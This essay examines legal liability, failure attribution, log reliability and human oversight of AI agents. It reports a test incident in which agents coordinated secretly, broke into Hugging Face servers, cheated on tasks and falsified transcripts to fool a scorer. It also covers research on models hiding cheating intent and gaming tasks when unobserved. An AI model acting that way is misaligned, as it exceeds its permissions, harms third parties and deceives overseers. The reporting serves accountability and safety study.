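### Treating an agent like an employee

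A company normally pays when its employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that courts should extend this rule to AI, so that whoever the system acts for would pay for the harm it does. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company should not owe people less care because it has replaced a human agent with a software one. A travel agency that would have to compensate a customer for a clerk's careless advice should also have to do so for a chatbot's.

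If the law treats an agent like an employee, the victim doesn't have to prove that managers were careless, but an employer usually pays only if the employee did something wrong. A court would still have to decide whether the agent acted as a reasonable clerk would have, and for that it would need to know what the agent was told and what it did. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further, proposing to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which a company pays however careful it was.

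Australia may move in a similar direction. On 24 November 2026, a parliamentary committee on AI published a final report. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* puts the number of recommendations at more than 40. Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises it as a call for the law to be able to hold those people or companies accountable. This would stop a company from blaming its agent, but the recommendation as summarised doesn't specify negligence or strict liability, and it is not yet law.

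Neely expects responsibility of this kind to make companies care about their records, as supporters of liability predict. He thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but an agent that spends money, commits the business or advises customers needs proper evidence of what someone authorised it to do. In a product demonstration he describes, an agent was allowed to issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model stopped a $40 one. A company that had to pay for wrong refunds might well set that limit without a regulator telling it to.

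### When the company cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company worth $5 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company expects to lose only $50,000, because it would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. A safeguard that cost $200,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but save the company only $25,000, so the company wouldn't buy it.

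Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. If the law required cover for the full $100 million, an insurer would have to charge about $1 million a year, plus its own costs. If it charged half as much to companies with the safeguard, the company could spend $200,000 on the safeguard and save $500,000 in premiums. A company that couldn't afford the premium would have to stop using the agent. Supporters would consider that the right result, since the company had been able to run the agent only by leaving the risk to other people.

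But the insurer has to know whether the safeguard is there and working. If it can't tell, it will charge everyone the same, and the company will save nothing by being careful, whereas uninsured it would have saved $25,000. Insurers would therefore probably demand logs, inspections or both. In practice, private insurers would then set many of the record-keeping rules, perhaps better than a regulator would, because they lose money when the rules are poor.

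Insurers are also used to car crashes, which mostly happen independently. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and no insurer may be willing to cover them all. International agreements on nuclear power are a partial precedent. They make a plant's operator pay regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance, but many countries cap what the operator owes, so taxpayers or victims bear the remaining cost of a very large accident. Weil proposes dealing with uninsurable risks by awarding extra damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A company would then pay for part of the catastrophe risk while it still had money. But judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to a catastrophe, which seems very hard to do well.

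The European directive lets countries use compensation funds, preferably without public money, when a liable company is insolvent, but it doesn't require insurance. A fund would help victims, but it would improve companies' incentives only if riskier companies had to pay more into it. By December 2030, the Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance.

### Causes that are hard to trace

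Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but someone still has to prove that the system caused the harm. Companies therefore still have a reason, though a weaker one, to avoid keeping logs. Suppose victims of a $1 million accident can prove the cause half the time without logs and 90% of the time with them. A strictly liable company would then expect to pay $500,000 without logs and $900,000 with them.

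If three companies' agents can all edit a patient's record and one enters the wrong dose, nobody may be able to tell which one did it without a log. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) covers two ways of handling such uncertainty. Under a threshold rule, a company pays in full if it probably caused the harm and otherwise pays nothing. Each agent has a one in three chance of being the cause, so the patient gets nothing. Under proportional liability, each company pays a third, so the patient gets full compensation, but two of the companies pay despite having done nothing wrong.

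Proportional liability would give innocent companies a reason to keep good records. A company whose log proved that its agent never opened the patient's file would pay nothing, and the other two would each pay half. But the company that made the mistake would have no reason to keep a log, and the others need trustworthy logs to clear themselves. Supporters of fixing responsibility in advance may therefore have to require companies to record at least enough to show which system acted, even if they leave everything else to the company that pays.

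### Several companies in one chain

An agent may combine one company's model, another's software and a third's data service, and a fourth company may deploy it. Ideally, the party best able to prevent the harm should pay for it, but the strongest party can often use contracts to make someone else pay. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that big developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems. Those companies often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify the risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees serious gaps in the law on agents, especially for model developers.

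One solution is to let the victim claim the whole amount from any liable company, as the European directive does where several companies are liable for the same damage. If a faulty component made the home-care agent dangerous, the man could sue the agent's maker, the component's maker or both. A company that paid him could then try to recover a share from the others. To do that, it would need to show which component failed, so it has a reason to demand useful logs from suppliers before buying from them. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim.

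This leaves the companies to argue among themselves about who did what, which they can afford better than a victim can. It helps less when the supplier is much more powerful than its customer. A small business can't easily make a leading AI developer hand over its logs, and it may have to either accept the developer's terms or do without the model. The directive also lets the maker of a finished product agree not to reclaim the money from a small software supplier. That protects small firms, but a supplier with such an agreement has less reason to take care.

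### Wrongs that money does not settle

Under the economic model, every harm has a price, and a company that can pay it may treat it as a fee. A court can award money to the family of someone who died, but few people would accept that a company may risk deaths as long as it can pay the damages. Supporters can answer that the threat of paying still prevents some deaths, and that an approval rule or a perfect log can't undo a death either. That answer is fair, but it depends on the size of the payments, because companies will take too little care if courts value a life too low.

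Governments can add criminal penalties. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported in November 2026 that the Australian government was considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable precautions against harm by its models. A criminal court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable and whether the company took them, normally to a higher standard of proof than in a claim for compensation. The court would need much of the evidence about care that strict liability was meant to make unnecessary.

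Money is also a poor substitute for a hearing. The welfare office could repay the woman who lost her benefits because she was in hospital, with interest and perhaps something for the distress. She could still object that nobody with the power to make an exception had listened to her before the payments stopped. A supporter of liability could accept that a person has to make decisions like this one, and only let whoever pays for the harm choose the safeguards where money can repair most of it.

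## Can a record show what a system did and why?

When a company has to explain, undo or pay for its agent's action, someone usually has to work out from records what the agent did. Those records may leave out part of what happened, contain false entries, or fail to show which step caused the harm or why the system acted as it did. In the email case, the log could lack an approval field or list an approval nobody gave. Even a complete and truthful log might not show whether the outside service, the agent or the employee caused the disclosure, or whether the agent reworded its draft to obey the rule or to get round it.

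### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

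Until they compared their records, neither company could tell what had happened, and neither knew that the other had the rest of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the discovery of the break-in to software that connected separate signals in the company's security data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while looking into a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

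Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. Few victims of an agent's mistake could afford a similar inquiry.

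Wijk and colleagues say these AI analysts were often unreliable. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that took some time to catch, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

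To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and some were probably cut off early. Because the check started from the board, it could not detect agents that communicated only through other channels, but other searches suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the messages. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

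The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators understood. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They saw the name PHASEONE throughout the messages and took it for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, with nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, they learned that PHASEONE was an agent. While active, it had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

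OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training and most of their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that the removals did not matter to their conclusions, except where noted.

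METR took no fee. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much its wording contributed to what the agents did.

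Despite these limits, the investigators established a detailed sequence of events for a very complicated incident, because OpenAI had kept the transcripts, cooperated, and twice invited them back to fill gaps. Someone who received a badly written email could not count on the same records or cooperation.

### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an earlier message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service. Testing resumed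 on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI reports that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The company had records of each event, but nobody put them together. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that each team saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript might see a model behaving oddly, a security team might see suspicious network activity, and an engineer might see a broken service. Each had a different usual response. Singh adds that monitoring more agents produces more records without necessarily showing how their actions are connected. An auditor could understand every run separately and still miss that one agent had passed a discovery to another.

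Nian and colleagues' conditions for auditability leave this gap because they mainly concern what a record shows about a single run. OpenAI could have scored well on every run and still missed the pattern across runs. A company that runs thousands of agents probably also needs someone whose job is to compare the runs and who has the authority to stop them.

Software might do part of that job. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI later tested its monitors of written reasoning on the incident. The monitors had not been running on the tests in which the incident occurred, but OpenAI concluded that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may somewhat overstate how well monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI assessed the system it was using by August, after it had studied the incident.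 Still, the transcripts seem to have contained enough evidence to raise an alarm in time.

### Entries that were false

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. These entries showed an agent issuing one command when it had run another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers searched for subtler ones and found none, but a careful forgery would be harder to find, so the true share could be higher.

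The agents' motive matters if a system's independence is to depend on its records. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be exploited. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and did not mention deceiving people. They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the code.

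If a company gave agents more freedom whenever their logs looked good, some agents might have a similar motive to falsify their logs. The tested agents were unusually persistent and took a test that many of them could not pass honestly, so nobody should assume that 7% of office agents would do the same. But a company can't simply assume that an agent's own log is honest.

A tamper-evident log would only have preserved these false entries, which is another reason to keep a second record on a system that the agent cannot reach. Some agents found logs that they could edit on their own virtual computers, and correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an entry after it was written, but they could not rule this out.

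### Which step caused the failure

An auditor with a complete and truthful record still has to work out which component, at which step, made a run fail. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started systematic work on it by collecting 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents had tried to answer questions that required tasks such as browsing websites and reading files.

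Zhang and colleagues define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then had language models read the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

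The logs in that collection, called Who&When, recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. If an agent reports the wrong population for a city, the log can't show whether it misread a web page or copied another agent's mistake. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. They built a new collection, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems. Its records include each component's inputs and tool results, along with the system's settings, and its software lets researchers rerun the systems.

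An AI judge given the full records named the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, it found the right step in only 17%. The judge also knew the correct answer to each question. When Chen and colleagues withheld the answer, its scores on the full records fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. Auditors often know what went wrong, such as which detail an email should not have disclosed, so the higher figures probably apply better to them.

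*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on part of the Who&When collection. The table compares the best scores from all three groups.

| Test | Failures | What the judge could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
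| TraceElephant | 220 | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Full record and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short transcripts, 2026 | 63 | Outputs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long transcripts, 2026 | 28 | Outputs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The models and failures differ, so only the TraceElephant rows are directly comparable. They suggest that recording inputs as well as outputs nearly doubles the chance of finding the right step.

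Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the 39.3% score on long transcripts. These average 29 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 28 long transcripts, and the model got 11 right. With so few transcripts, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%, and the next-best models were only one transcript behind. The test did not include the newest models, which may do better.

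An engineer can use a tool like this to decide where to start reading, but a court that used it to decide who pays would blame the wrong component in roughly a fifth to a third of cases and the wrong step in more than half.

Better methods can raise these scores without a stronger model. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps and found the failing step in 29.1% of long transcripts, compared with 18.9% for the best model working without it. Zheng and colleagues found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers reveal. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one of them, Qwen 7B, identified the step in 48% of short transcripts, while the model identified it in at most 14% when asked. No classifier exceeded 29% on long transcripts.

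### When people disagree about the cause

Part of the difficulty may be that some failures have no single cause. Before settling uncertain cases by discussion, Chen and colleagues' expert annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. A newer version of Who&When, which *DeFA* (2026) uses, accepts more than one answer for some failures.

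Researchers also define the cause of a failure differently. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues don't treat an early mistake as decisive if a later component was supposed to catch it. They assign the failure to the point where that component failed to catch the mistake.

In the email case, these definitions lead to different conclusions about who is to blame. Suppose the agent put a customer's private data in the draft and the employee approved it. Either correcting the draft or refusing to approve it would have prevented the disclosure. Zhang and colleagues' rule assigns blame to the draft because it came earlier, while Chen and colleagues' rule assigns it to the approval, provided that checking was the employee's job. Both rules can be applied to the same log, and adding fields to it would not settle which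 definition is right. A company therefore needs to say before an incident who has to catch which mistakes. Otherwise, the blame may depend on which definition is chosen, and whoever chooses it may have an interest in the result.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes no log is available, for example because an employee pasted an agent's text into a report or because several companies each refuse to share their records. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to identify which agent wrote which part of a text in such cases.

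One method hides a signature in each agent's writing. As an agent chooses each token, a secret key makes some choices slightly more likely. The pattern is hard to detect in one sentence but becomes statistically detectable over a longer passage. An auditor with a register of the keys moves a window along the text, scores the text in each window against every agent's key, and looks for places where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, this assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

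Finding out which agent caused a failure was much harder. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts, the method identified the responsible agent in 21.5 to 24.5% of failures, compared with 0 to 4.2% without the hidden signature. With the names intact, ordinary methods identified the agent in 35 to 54% of failures. The signature helped very little in identifying the step that failed.

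The method also requires every agent to carry a key before it writes anything. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signature, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge it. Nian and colleagues add that such recovery cannot check whether an agent followed a rule or repair a record that someone has altered. In the email case, an auditor might learn which of two agents wrote the sentence with the private data, but not whether an employee approved it.

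### Running the agent again

An investigator who suspects a particular step could change it and re-run the system from there to see whether the failure disappears. In Chen and colleagues' tests, doing this raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct identifications across 220 failures. One difficulty is that the same agent may act differently the second time, even with the same inputs.

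Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its estimated probability. Engineers can often set a model to always take the most probable token instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that some leading models may no longer offer this setting, and that the output of models running on a supplier's servers can vary even with it.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the number in a batch can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost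 equally probable. A different token early in a run can lead the agent to use a different tool and then reach a different result.

A supplier may also update a model without changing its name or telling customers, so a replay months later may test a different system. The world may have changed too, for example because someone corrected the database the agent consulted.

Replaying a recorded run can fail to reproduce it even when no model is involved. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the code recorded from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they restored only the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the 26 extra mismatches affected only the printed output, so the gap shrank to four runs when they compared just the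 databases and test results. In one case, though, the same request produced the same reply but changed the database differently, which a log of requests and replies would not have shown.

The most dependable remedy is to record everything that could vary, including the model's own outputs, and play it back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) did this for six failures and got identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. The method can also replay part of a run from the record and run the rest live with new code, to check whether a repair would have prevented the failure. The tests distinguished faulty code from repaired code in all six cases, but they used simulated models, and six is a very small sample.

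Playing back a recording shows what happened, but it has limits once an investigator changes something. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed list of tool replies isn't enough if the agent asks a new question. If the email agent looks up a different customer on the second run, the recording contains no reply to that lookup. Someone must then decide what the tool should return, and that decision may affect the result.

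A company can instead make the model itself repeatable. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, a model on the company's own computer gives exactly the same output for the same input if it has a fixed random seed and handles one request at a time. *AgentReplay* (2026) adds that forcing consistent arithmetic restricts how an operator can divide the work among processors. A company that rents its model usually has little control over how the supplier runs it.

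When exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the agent many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often it fails. In an invented example, the email agent might disclose private data in 18 of 20 runs when the outside service returns too much, and in 1 of 20 when the service returns only what was requested. The service's error is then very probably an important cause, even if no run matches the original word for word. But results varied even when the error was present, since the agent avoided the disclosure twice, so the investigator still can't be certain that the original run would have avoided it without the error.

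### How far to trust written reasoning

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be logged. In the Hugging Face incident, it was the main evidence of motive. Agents discussed cheating explicitly. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead, while others called it unethical and refused to join. Wijk and colleagues relied on such passages to conclude that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

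Written reasoning can also mislead. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out plausible working that led to 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

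Both of those models date from early 2025, and results since then vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models. Their reasoning reflected what drove the answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, and training method predicted the score better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier findings that reliability also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether errors inserted into the reasoning affected what followed, and it linked the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task. An auditor therefore can't apply a score from one test to an agent doing different work.

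Hints are also artificial, since few real prompts contain a planted answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unreliable reasoning on prompts without hints. Leading models may answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the written justifications must be wrong. The paper also reports cases where the reasoning contained nothing false but left out important parts of the decision. Such omissions are harder for an auditor to notice than contradictions.

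Training can make omissions from written reasoning more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions but still often cheated. The researchers recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on written reasoning.

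If a company trains its agents to avoid whatever its auditors object to in their written reasoning, the logs may improve more than the agents' behaviour does. The company could avoid this by using the reasoning only to find problems, and then correcting the agents' actions. It would also have to accept logs that contain embarrassing statements, which its lawyers may object to.

Experiments can test a motive more directly than reading a record can. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* studies task gaming, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the task as intended, by changing what models believe and observing whether their behaviour changes. DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on whether it believed anyone was overseeing it, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it could earn points for partial success. This suggests more than a crude habit,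 which would probably not respond to such details.

An investigator could use the same method in the email case, where the company's rule blocked the agent's first draft. The investigator could run the agent again, first with an explanation of why the data was private and then with a filter that was easier to fool. If the agent removed the data in the first rerun but only disguised it in the second, it was probably trying to satisfy the filter rather than the purpose of the rule. That would be evidence of what the agent tends to do, but not proof of why it acted as it did originally.

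These experiments require access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped running the model and restricted access to its files. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with only the model's written reasoning as evidence of its motives.

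Some audits don't need to establish why a system made a decision. If a welfare office refuses someone's application, an official can check whether the facts in the file and the rule support the refusal without knowing how the software reached it. But a refusal that passes this check may still have been made for a bad reason. Suppose the rules leave some discretion, and the software refuses 10% of applicants from one district and 5% of applicants in similar circumstances from another. Each refusal might look defensible on its own. An auditor could discover the difference only by comparing many cases, so the office would have to keep records of the people it approved as well as those it refused.

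## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

All four views on independence rely on someone to check what a system does, such as an employee approving an email, an auditor reading transcripts or an insurer inspecting a client's safeguards. The refund calculation was based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. In experiments, the share they catch varies greatly, and it seems to depend a lot on how rare the errors are and whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

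### Why people miss what they are watching for

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial plants and aviation. Designers automate a job because they think operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both tasks. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and taking over requires skills that fade without practice. She also doubted the common remedy of making operators log instrument readings, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

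In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how a target's rarity affects how often people miss it. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing the work of an agent that seldom makes mistakes is also searching for something rare.

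Automation bias makes this worse. It is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to be reassured when no warning appears, even if other evidence points the other way. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that usually warned them of events and recommended a response. When the aid failed to warn them, these students noticed only 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

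Professionals make the same kind of mistake. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
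| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. A good clinical product would err much less often than this one, which might make doctors trust it more and check it less. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and people may be more careful when it does.

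### Does requiring a reviewer help?

Ben Green thinks requiring human review can do active harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten. If the software had to work alone, the office would probably have to fix it or give it up. If an official signs each refusal, the office can say the official will catch the errors and blame the official when that doesn't happen, so nobody has to defend the decision to buy the software.

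The best evidence that human reviewers do catch mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports to investigate, with help from a score that predicts the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

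Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers didn't simply approve the algorithm's recommendations, and their decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate, and the results on accuracy were less clear.

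They also had an advantage over the students and radiologists, because they had heard what the caller alleged, which the score left out. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, suggests that such advantages matter. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results where the AI was better.

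As systems improve, it becomes harder to justify keeping reviewers who only recheck the system's work. Once an agent writes and checks emails better than an employee does, the employee adds nothing by rereading them. But an employee who knows that the customer is getting divorced and that a partner reads the shared inbox can still stop a disclosure the agent could not have foreseen.

The evidence from Allegheny County weakens Green's pessimism about human oversight more than it weakens his proposed remedy. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system goes into service. The county's hotline might well pass such a test.

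### What a 97% approval rate means

For AI agents, the most cited figures come from Anthropic, whose users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber gives 93% in *the human in the loop illusion*. Neither figure shows how many bad requests the users caught. Here are three hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
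|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Catches only the obvious | 300 | 30 | 0 | 97% |

The first reviewer catches every bad request, the second catches about 3%, and the third catches 10%. To tell the reviewers apart, a company needs to know how many requests were bad, which it could estimate by having an expert check a random sample of a few hundred. Response times would also help, because someone who approves a 40-line command in half a second has not read it.

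Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the work between a user's messages. Anthropic describes a gradual build-up of trust, and the two trends together suggest that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the same study but reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. An interruption doesn't show that the user caught an error, because people also interrupt to add something they forgot.

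Data from other firms is more limited. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code sessions with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It treats the agents with the longest turns as the most autonomous. This gives some indication of how long people leave an agent alone and could show whether they get more done, but the data can't distinguish an absent user from one who reads every line without typing.

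The figures for automatic approval will also become harder to interpret, because Claude Code's automated check is now the default for many users. A session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to trust the agent.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the work live, and steering the agent by setting its instructions and limits before it starts.

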